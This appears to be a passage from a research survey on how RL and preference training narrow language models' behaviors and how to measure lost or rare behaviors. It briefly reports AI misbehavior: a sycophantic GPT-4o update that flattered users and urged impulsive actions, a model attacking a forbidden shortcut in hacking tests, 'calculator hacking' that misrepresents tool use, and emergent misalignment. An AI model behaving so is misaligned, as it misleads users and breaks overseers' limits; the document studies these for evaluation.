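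Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with standard RLVR for 20 passes over about 7,500 math problems, then tested with 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks. Before training, the model solved 711 of these and failed 265. After training, it solved 38 of the 265 but failed 152 of the 711. Coverage fell by 11.7 points, a net figure that doesn't show the 38 newly solved problems.

The model made its gains early, solving 70 of the 265 problems after two passes. It solved about half of the 265 at one or more of the six checkpoints. Wu and colleagues saw a similar trend when they trained a different model with DAPO. On OlympiadBench, that model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 training steps, but had gained only 5 and lost 61 after 300 steps.

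The evidence for new abilities is weaker than the evidence for losses, because chance alone makes some rarely solved problems appear gained and others lost. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, the trained model solved only 3 at least five times in 256 attempts. Of the 152 lost, the starting model had solved 32 at least five times, and chance would seldom explain losing a problem solved that often. Chen and colleagues are right that a decline in pass@256 doesn't rule out new solutions, but their counts show far more losses than gains.

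They attribute the losses to what they call overtraining. A small increase in a problem's success rate p changes its pass@k in proportion to

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

This quantity shrinks very quickly as p grows. If the model solves a training problem once in eight attempts and we take p to be 1/8, then pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is about 1.4 × 10^−15 below 1. More training on this problem can make the model solve it more reliably but can't noticeably raise its pass@256. But the training can change the shared parameters in ways that make the model lose rare solutions to other problems.

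One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that p is 1/8. If a problem has a 1% success rate, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one success, and its pass@256 is only 92%. Eight failures also don't show that the model can't solve a problem. If the problem's pass@256 is 90%, all eight attempts will still fail 93% of the time.

To test the account, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on problems it never solved in eight attempts, and other copies only on problems it solved once, four times or eight times. They re-sorted the problems as the model changed. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both harder benchmarks they tested. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

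The model can still learn from a problem when all eight attempts fail, because the algorithm in this experiment gives each wrong answer a negative reward. Training makes those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others, including any correct ones. GRPO would provide almost no signal in this case because all the attempts have the same score.

The paper's method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives each problem a weight based on the formula above, averaged over the values of p that are plausible given the number of successes. In the main experiment, a problem with no successes gets about three times the weight of a problem with one, and problems with four or more get no weight. The table compares the method with the starting model and with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

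| Benchmark | Pass@1, starting model | Pass@1, gating | Pass@256, starting model | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Gating kept most of the improvement in pass@1 and avoided the decline in pass@256. The gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30, from a single training run. Problems gained and lost could have cancelled out in the unchanged 78.5% on OlympiadBench, as they did in the unchanged 24.0% on LiveBench. Finding out whether gating preserves particular solutions would require listing the problems gained and lost under it, as Chen and colleagues did for standard RLVR.

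Stopping training earlier also helps. Between the fifth and twentieth passes of standard training, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Zhou's remedy is nearly the opposite of this one. Zhou trains as usual on problems with at least one success in eight attempts and shields those with none, while Chen and colleagues concentrate on the problems with none and ignore those with many. Both remedies improved on standard training in their own experiments, so there may be more than one way to avoid the damage. The researchers agree that updates from problems the model can already solve endanger its rare solutions to others.

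### Two studies with many gains and few losses

Some studies found far more gains than losses. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that Databricks built by training GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, with reinforcement learning to answer questions from large document collections. One version learned to write reports on biomedical questions. These reports are scored rather than marked right or wrong, so the paper uses max@k, the average of the best score in k attempts. After three rounds of training, the agent's max@2 was higher than the starting model's max@16.

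Another version learned to find a person or thing that meets several conditions. The researchers gave both models 16 attempts at each training question and sorted the questions by the result:

- Of the questions that the starting model never got right, 37.2% became partly solved, meaning that some attempts succeeded.
- Of the partly solved questions, 33.3% became fully solved, with all 16 attempts correct.
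- Of the fully solved questions, 6.4% became partly solved and none became unsolved.

The researchers had removed the never-solved and fully solved questions before training, so the agent's progress on the never-solved ones didn't come from practicing them. Even without training, the agent would have solved some of them by luck in a second set of 16 attempts, but probably not more than a third.

The absence of losses in *KARL* is less informative, because it applies to questions that the starting model answered correctly 16 times out of 16, which are the least likely to be lost. But in 120 of the 152 losses that Chen and colleagues found, the starting model had succeeded in fewer than five of 256 attempts. A comparable loss in *KARL* would be a partly solved question that became unsolved.

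Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger counterexample in *AUXSPEC*. They trained models to write program specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, in the proof-checking language Lean. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on other problems. The reward came from compiling each specification, running it on test cases and having language models judge it.

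The fine-tuned model and the final model each had up to 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems. Of these problems, 256 were solved by both models, 33 by only the final model, 1 by only the fine-tuned model, and 10 by neither. Retention was therefore 99.6% and discovery 11.4%. The final model also solved more problems with eight attempts (88.2%) than the fine-tuned model did with 256 (85.7%).

The fine-tuned model might have solved some of the 33 problems with more attempts, since its coverage rose by 2.7 points when the budget doubled from 128 to 256. The checks are also imperfect. Experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed, and a single false acceptance in 256 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. But neither limitation is nearly large enough to reverse the 33-to-1 balance.

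### Task, starting model and budget

The number of attempts explains part of the contrast with *KARL*. On the leg-counting puzzle, ProRL scored 30% at 16 attempts and its starting model scored 16%. The starting model scored higher only after 128 attempts, so a study that stopped at 16 would have recorded a clear gain in coverage. A problem that a model solves in four of 256 attempts has only about a 22% chance of being solved at least once in 16. The number of attempts can't explain the result in *AUXSPEC*, though, because Chen and colleagues found 152 losses while also using 256 attempts.

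The starting model may matter more. ProRL began with a model already trained on the reasoning of a much larger one, and it got 54.5% of its math answers right. The fine-tuned model in *AUXSPEC* was right only 18.7% of the time on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues note that the ProRL developers also reported the largest expansions where the starting model was weak. But a model that is usually wrong on the first attempt can still solve most problems if it gets enough attempts. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model already solved 86% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning then added 33 of the remaining 43. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained only 48 of 841 problems.

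The task and the training may explain some of this difference. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit to specifications that compiled but failed a test, or that passed the tests but restated an algorithm. In 37% of the groups of attempts, no specification passed every check. A right-or-wrong reward would have made these groups useless for training, but partial credit produced usable differences in 88% of them. This addresses the lack of signal that Zhou blames for the losses. Wang and colleagues' model also went through its training problems only once, compared with 20 times in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them directly would require changing one feature at a time and counting the losses.

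Losses also vary by subject within a single model. ProRL-1.5B-v1 still solved 96% of the math questions its starting model had solved. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it kept only 75 of 101 and gained 3. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, and training on problems with checkable solutions did little to preserve such facts.

A model can still narrow when trained on the specification task. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate the 27-billion-parameter one, using outputs the smaller model had generated. On the easier part of a separate benchmark, pass@1 rose from 39.8% to 44.7%, but pass@4 fell from 75.9% to 63.0%. The smaller model had begun to overuse one form of specification, which rose from 12.5% to 58.8% of its outputs on the main test set.

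Even the favorable count of 33 to 1 depends on starting the comparison after supervised fine-tuning and including only specifications. On AIME 2025, the original Qwen3.8-27B got 84.1% of its answers right. Fine-tuning on specifications cut this to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning brought it back up to 69.3%, still nearly 15 points below the original model.

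## Missing by default or beyond reach: can a lost behavior be elicited?

A math problem is a request for its solution, so an evaluator who gives a reasoning model thousands of attempts has asked for the behavior every time. But an open question allows many answers, so a model that always recommends a fixed itinerary when asked how to plan a trip may still be able to argue for leaving the days open if told to. A behavior that has disappeared from ordinary use can therefore be in one of three states, and two tests distinguish them.

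| State | Many samples from a neutral prompt | Explicit request |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | appears | may or may not become more common |
| Absent by default | doesn't appear | appears |
| Beyond reach of the requests tried | doesn't appear | doesn't appear |

In the worked example, the company's new model never admits ignorance. The company could instruct it in the prompt to do so when it can't answer a question, then test it on some questions that it can answer and some that it can't. If the model admits ignorance only on the ones it can't answer, the added instruction fixes the product. If it doesn't, or if it now claims ignorance about everything, the company probably has to retrain it.

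A diversity score on neutral prompts can't show whether a behavior is missing by default or beyond reach, because it depends only on the replies to those prompts. For example, Dierking and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini toward one side of various value questions. At every training strength, the model favored the trained side by default on nearly all questions. But when told to take each side in turn, the most weakly trained version complied on more than 80% of the questions and the most strongly trained on fewer than 25%.

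### Training toward one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. The dimensions cover attitudes to hierarchy, individualism, uncertainty, competitive achievement, the long term and indulgence. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end, or pole, of a dimension.

For each model and method, Dierking and colleagues trained twelve copies, one toward each pole. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family, and ran three tests:

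1. Default: ask the question without mentioning a viewpoint, and count how often the model favors the trained pole.
2. Steering: describe one pole as a principle and tell the model to follow it without exception. Repeat with the other pole. A question passes only if the model favors the requested answer both times.
3. Recognition: describe a pole and ask which answer matches it, whatever the model itself prefers. Again, a question passes only if the model is right for both poles.

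In a free-text version of the first two tests, the model answered in its own words, and a language model rated each answer's position from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The table shows the average ratings for Llama 3.1. The last column describes a repair the researchers tried afterward.

| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning toward one pole | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favors trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
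| Follows instructions for both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default (7 = trained pole) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows instructions (7 = fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting values of 50% and 4.00 follow automatically from having one run in each direction on every dimension, but the fall in steerability does not. Most of the fall came early, with steerability already down to 27% after 48 of roughly 1,400 training steps. Steerability was also about 1% on work and family questions, so the training had affected the underlying value and not only the topics it covered.

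The free-text results are much milder. When instructed to argue for the pole that training had opposed, the final models still scored 5.12, on the requested side of neutral. So the opposing view was beyond reach when the models had to pick an answer, but still available in a weaker form when they could write their own. An evaluator should test requests in the format users will see.

The multiple-choice test also counts a rare answer as missing. It checks only which answer is more probable, so a model that would give the requested answer in 49 of 100 samples fails, just like one that would never give it.

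Under RLHF, the default depended on the KL penalty β (the paper reports 1/β). Within the usual range, the share of questions on which the model favored the trained pole rose from 57% at β = 0.1 to 91% at β = 0.01. Disagreement among raters did little to prevent this shift. At the weakest penalty, β = 0.001, the share was 92% with unanimous labels, 93% when the preference was reversed on a random quarter of the training questions, and still 70% with a 55–45 split.

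Dierking and colleagues conclude that more training pressure means less steerability. Their evidence is good for supervised fine-tuning and DPO but mixed for RLHF. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster under weaker penalties, but in free text, the models with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) ended up less steerable (4.31) than those with the weaker one (β = 0.001, 5.38). The multiple-choice figures are also less reliable here, because at β = 0.1 the models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%.

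### Can't or won't

A model might fail to take a requested side because it can't identify which answer belongs to that side, or because it can identify the answer but gives a different one. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to separate these explanations. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, and steering rarely succeeded without recognition. They therefore attribute most of the loss to failed recognition, and only a small share to models recognizing the right answer but not giving it.

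But to pass the recognition test, a model has to choose the answer that training taught it to avoid. A model with a strong habit of choosing the trained answer would fail both tests even if it understood the opposing view. The free-text results suggest that some understanding survived, since a model can hardly argue for a view without some idea of what it implies.

To repair the loss, the researchers fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on questions the models had not trained on. Because these abilities returned so quickly, they were probably suppressed rather than erased. The default mostly stayed the same, although in one of the twelve runs the share favoring the trained pole fell to 35%. The repair also harmed the free-text answers, 13% of which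 were unusable, and in one run 79% were.

Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. A second experiment gives more reason for doubt. It used 719 political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagreed. Before training, the model followed instructions for both sides on 46% of the test questions but recognized both sides on only 13%, so on at least 33% it could be steered to both sides without recognizing both, even though steering is supposedly the harder task. Fine-tuning toward one group then lowered steerability to 31% while recognition rose to 33%, so the two abilities don't always decline together. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

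### Characters that become cruder

People also ask models to play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this ability in two GPT and two Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training tends to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data behaves badly on unrelated prompts. Copies fine-tuned on secure code served as controls. Each version played 100 characters, including a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 items from a morality questionnaire from 0 to 5, ten times each.

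The researchers measured how far the characters' average ratings differed from one another. This spread rose by 70% on average after the insecure-code training, which an evaluator could easily mistake for richer role-play. It probably rose because answers moved to the ends of the scale. If two characters used to rate a statement 2 and 3 and now rate it 0 and 5, their ratings are five times as far apart, but both have lost their moderate opinions. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%.

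The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as the inverse of the average variation when the same character answers the same question again. Robustness fell by 75%, so variation roughly quadrupled. But it also fell by 60% in the secure-code controls, so much of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. Three other harmful datasets, tested on two Qwen models with gentler training settings, increased variation by only 4–16%.

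A general loss of ability doesn't explain the results. None of the four models lost detectable accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors in 300 attempts at a simple lookup task with the same answer format. In Qwen3's final layer, the differences between characters spread over 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after training than before. However, the insecure and secure versions differed by only about half a percentage point when averaged over all layers.

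This is close to the strongest grade of evidence, because a measure of variety rose while role-play got worse. But the ability declined and did not disappear, and both measures average over the characters, so they don't show which characters the models could no longer play well.

### Released models and training for coverage

Dierking and colleagues trained models to take the same side of one value dispute a thousand times in a row to isolate the effect of one-sided training. They say the setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many goals. They also ran each configuration only once. The near-total loss of steerability is therefore best seen as an extreme case.

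Released models show a much smaller loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. It tested a broader form of steerability, in which a model must adjust its predictions of what comes next to new information in the prompt, such as a person's earlier survey answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 and raised it in 8.

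The losses in accuracy were often small. On questions from the World Values Survey, for example, instruction tuning lowered the three models' accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points. But predicting a stranger's opinion from a few answers is hard even for the pretrained models, which were right only about 42% of the time, so accuracy had less room to fall than in the CDEval experiments.

The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a pretrained model and trains it on collections of outputs that fit the same description, such as many people's opinions or draws from a random process. Each training example contains a description followed by several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict the outputs but not the description. The first output could be any of them, so the model does best by spreading its probability the way the collection does, which trains coverage. For later outputs,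 it does best by also learning from the ones it has already seen, which trains steerability.

Sorensen and colleagues measured coverage by giving the models 22 tasks with many valid answers and counting the distinct valid ones among 100 outputs. Given only a description, the tuned Gemma produced 40.5 on average, Llama 37.4 and Qwen 32.2. The best other version of each model produced 6.2, 24.0 and 10.1, respectively. The tuned models also matched human opinion and other target distributions at least as well as the pretrained models in 20 of 21 comparisons. On steerability, they mostly just equaled the pretrained models.

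The tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests, and on open-ended chat prompts they often ignored specific requirements such as a five-word limit. The count of distinct answers doesn't show whether any particular rare answer came back.

### Setting the mix of views in advance

Spectrum Tuning reproduces whatever mix its training data contain. Dierking and colleagues propose a method that lets a developer choose the mix. The developer names the views that matter and gives each a target share q(s). Training then maximizes reward as usual, with the usual KL penalty β, but also subtracts a penalty with weight w when the model's mix of views departs from the target. If p(s) is the share that view s would have at the optimum of standard RLHF, its new share is proportional to

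p(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, where a = w/(w + β)

A larger w moves the mix closer to the target. In the company's example, standard training with β = 0.1 reduced admissions of ignorance from one in 25 replies to about one in 4,200. With the original mix as the target and w at 0.1, the rate recovers to about one in 310. With w at 0.9, it recovers to about one in 41. Setting a target protects a named behavior directly, which the entropy bonus in Soft Preference Learning doesn't do.

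The protection covers only what the developer has named. Dierking and colleagues prove that the relative frequencies of replies within each view stay exactly as standard RLHF would leave them. A minority argument for a protected view can therefore still disappear.

Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen dimension and to rate the stance of each reply from 1 to 7. In two trial runs, it rewarded one pole of one dimension while protecting the mix of stances on another. In the first run, the model's probability of choosing the rewarded pole by default rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target on the protected dimension, attitudes to hierarchy, fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell proportionally less, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions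 and the two goals conflicted.

The practical version pools stances over all relevant prompts to save samples. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, and a user asking a particular question would still get only one view. The researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

### Asking for several answers at once

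A user can sometimes get around a narrow default without retraining the model. With the method in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke.

The idea follows from their account of why models narrow. They argue that raters prefer familiar text, so the reward for a reply includes a bonus of α times its log-probability under the starting model. At the RLHF optimum, replies of equal merit then have probabilities proportional to

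π_ref(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If α equals β, γ is 2, and a reply that used to be ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters favored the more typical reply, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so they support the direction of the effect but don't give a value for γ.

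On this account, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for a set of jokes with probabilities gives the most typical set, which should resemble the variety in the pretraining data. Models asked directly for a US state kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. Claude 4 Sonnet, when asked for a distribution instead, gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

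Zhang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, through its training stages. After DPO, its poems had 23.8% of the base model's semantic diversity when the prompt asked for one poem, and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Much of the variety missing from the single-poem responses could therefore still be elicited with a different prompt.

It is less clear that the probabilities cause the improvement. In a study where people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, verbalized sampling 3.01 and a plain request for five jokes 2.93. Verbalized sampling had a clearer lead over the plain list for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses questions with many answers to compare verbalized sampling with a request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% and the original verbalized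 sampling prompt 77.6%.

Changing the question can also make the answers more varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the prompt in five open-ended survey tasks raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average. Superficial changes that did not alter the meaning raised it by only 0.01.

Nearly all these results are averages, so they show that variety returned but not which answers came back. The closest any result comes to tracking a specific behavior is a test in which models played people being asked to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated people sometimes resisted or changed their minds, and they gave amounts closer to those of real participants. But Zhang and colleagues illustrate the resistance with sample conversations and don't count how often it occurred.

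Verbalized sampling is most useful to someone who doesn't know what is missing, because it can produce answers nobody thought to request. It doesn't change what other users see. Someone who asks for one joke still gets the usual one, unless the product's developer asks the model for a list behind the scenes and draws from it.

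## Measuring each behavior separately

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and started to reverse it four days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained how the update passed its review.

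The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behavior discourage it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

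The broad results looked good, but no test measured the particular behavior that had changed. A review with the same gap can miss the loss of a target behavior. The case is not evidence about entropy or recall, because none of the tests was a diversity score. It also concerns the growth of an unwanted behavior, and OpenAI gave no figures for a wanted one that declined. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

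### From a named behavior to two rates

Suppose OpenAI had wanted to protect the opposite behavior, which is telling a user about a serious flaw in a plan the user is excited about. The measurement could work like this:

1. Name the behavior before looking at the new model's replies.
2. Write 500 messages that present a plan with a serious flaw and 500 that present a sound plan. Write a rule for deciding whether a reply points out a serious flaw.
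3. Send the same messages to the old and new models, with the same instructions, tools and sampling settings.
4. Report both models' rates, with an interval for the difference.
5. List the messages on which the behavior appeared and disappeared separately.
6. Repeat this for every target behavior, and report the largest loss next to the average change.

The test includes sound plans because a model that criticizes everything would pass a test made up only of bad plans. A developer's published rules are one source of behaviors to test, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against such rules. Other sources are users' complaints and the old model's most valued replies.

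Suppose the old model points out the flaw in 450 of the 500 bad plans and the new one in 400, a drop from 90% to 80%. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent, the 95% interval for the drop is 5.6 to 14.4 points. Because both models answered the same messages, the evaluator can also count 70 flaws that only the old model pointed out and 20 that only the new one did. These correspond to the negative and positive flips of the image classifiers. Comparing the replies in pairs narrows the interval to between 6.4 and 13.6 points.

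Reporting the largest loss separately keeps gains in other behaviors from hiding it in an average. But the largest of many measured losses is usually exaggerated by chance, so the evaluator should measure that behavior again with fresh samples before reporting how much it declined.

Settings are easiest to match with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they estimated a separate rate for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared these estimates with the rates after release.

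### How many outputs it takes

Rare behaviors matter in a product with many users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the withdrawn update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them has one conversation a week, a behavior that appears in one conversation in 10,000 will appear in 50,000 conversations a week.

If a behavior doesn't appear in n outputs, the highest rate p consistent with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, zero cases in 300 outputs rule out a rate above about 1%.

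This bound applies only to the kinds of prompts in the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test that gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an off-limits shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero rate is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

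An evaluator who wants to show that a behavior has become rarer has to compare two rates, p₁ and p₂. For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual normal approximation gives the number of outputs needed from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.1% takes about 1,060 outputs per model. The evaluator would then expect about 11 cases from the old model and one from the new. The approximation behind this sample size is rough for counts this small, but an exact test has nearly the same chance of detecting the difference.

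Testing many behaviors requires more outputs. At a 5% threshold, tests of 200 unchanged behaviors would produce about ten false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 200, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.66 and raises the requirement to about 2,700 outputs per model.

Without rates, a list of the behaviors that appeared in the old model's sample but not in the new one's can include many that are missing only by chance. If a behavior has a rate of 1/n, a sample of n outputs has about a 63% chance of containing it and a 37% chance of missing it. If two such samples come from the same unchanged model, the behavior will therefore appear in the first but not the second about 23% of the time (0.63 × 0.37). If 200 behaviors had that rate, about 46 would seem to disappear and about as many others would seem to be new.

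An evaluator should therefore compare the old model with itself before comparing it with the new one. The first comparison also reveals faults in the test setup. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users, then compared its behavior with how it had behaved in actual use. Any consistent difference had to come from the simulation, since the model and the conversations were the same. These differences accounted for most of the study's largest forecasting errors.

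The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An evaluator who compared simulated replies from a new model with real replies from an old one could easily mistake a gap that large for the loss of a behavior. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

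### When a language model does the counting

Nobody wants to read thousands of replies for each of 200 behaviors, so evaluators usually have a language model judge them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's mistakes distort the reported rate. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real cases that the judge recognizes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unmarked. If the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

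p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

This table applies the formula to a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

The judge wrongly detects the behavior in 1% of replies that lack it, so the measured rate is still 1% after the behavior vanishes. The judge overstates every rate below about 9%, and a tenfold decline from 1% to 0.1% looks like a decline of less than half. These errors raise the number of outputs needed to detect that decline from 1,060 to about 3,600 per model, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

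The evaluator can correct the reported rate by solving the formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a reported 1.89%, this gives 0.0089/0.89, or 1%. But people have to label a sample of replies to estimate q₀ and q₁, and a small sample leaves too much uncertainty when the behavior is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs but also marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%. A correction with that much uncertainty can't show whether a behavior with a rate of 1% has disappeared.

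Most of the human labels should therefore go to replies without the behavior. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a best split of about 33 labeled replies without the behavior for each one with it, assuming the judge in the table and a true rate of 1%. They recommend labeling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten replies of each kind, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels.

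A judge can also miss real cases and report zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer transactions. The paper points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked how much the judge misses. If a judge recognizes 20% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the evaluator has to divide the rule-of-three bound of 3/n by 0.2, which gives 15/n.

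The judge's error rates may also differ between the two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the rates are the same for each. Suppose the old model writes "I don't know" and the new one writes "I can't confirm that". A judge that misses the second wording will report a loss when only the phrasing has changed. The evaluator should have people label replies from each model and compare the judge's error rates on the two.

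### Reaching behaviors too rare to sample

Evaluators can measure a rare behavior with fewer replies by using prompts that call for it. Suppose a model admits ignorance in 1% of ordinary replies but in 20% of replies to a set of very obscure questions. If both rates fall tenfold, an evaluator needs about 44 replies per model to distinguish 20% from 2% on the obscure questions, compared with 1,060 to distinguish 1% from 0.1% in ordinary replies.

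However, rates on such prompts don't show how often users will see the behavior. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and the company warns that error rates on them don't represent average use. Williams and colleagues also looked at kinds of misbehavior whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. They found that the challenging prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in only 7 of 13 cases, while continuing a random sample of conversations did so in 12 of 13.

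Thirteen cases is a small number, and the simulation was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it beat a simple forecast of no change on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average error was no lower. It did better where the rates had really changed, beating the simple forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Targeted prompts are still useful for checking whether a behavior exists, but measuring how common it is requires a sample of ordinary use.

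Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can also calculate how likely it is to write a saved example of a behavior, so even rare behaviors can be measured without waiting for the model to produce them. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a method that computes the probabilities two models give to the same text, roughly word by word, and then groups the passages where they differ. To track admissions of ignorance, for example, an evaluator could save 100 good ones from the old model and check whether the new model gives them much lower probabilities.

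A lower probability may only mean that the new model tends to use different wording. The evaluator should also score direct answers written in the old model's style, and check whether the probability of the admissions fell more. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with ProRL, whose likelihoods also fell on questions that neither version could solve. The method also requires probabilities that companies don't always provide.

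Finally, an evaluator can extrapolate from the prompts most likely to bring out a behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for unwanted behaviors, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behavior. The forecast works as follows:

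1. Measure the elicitation probability p for a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to ln n, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the top 10 of the 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the best has one of 1%. Then −ln p is 6.9 at 0.1% and 4.6 at 1%, a drop of one third. If, for simplicity, the line passes through these two points, −ln p drops by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 3.1 at 10,000 prompts and 2.0 at 100,000. The best of 10,000 prompts should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 5%, and the best of 100,000 about 13%.

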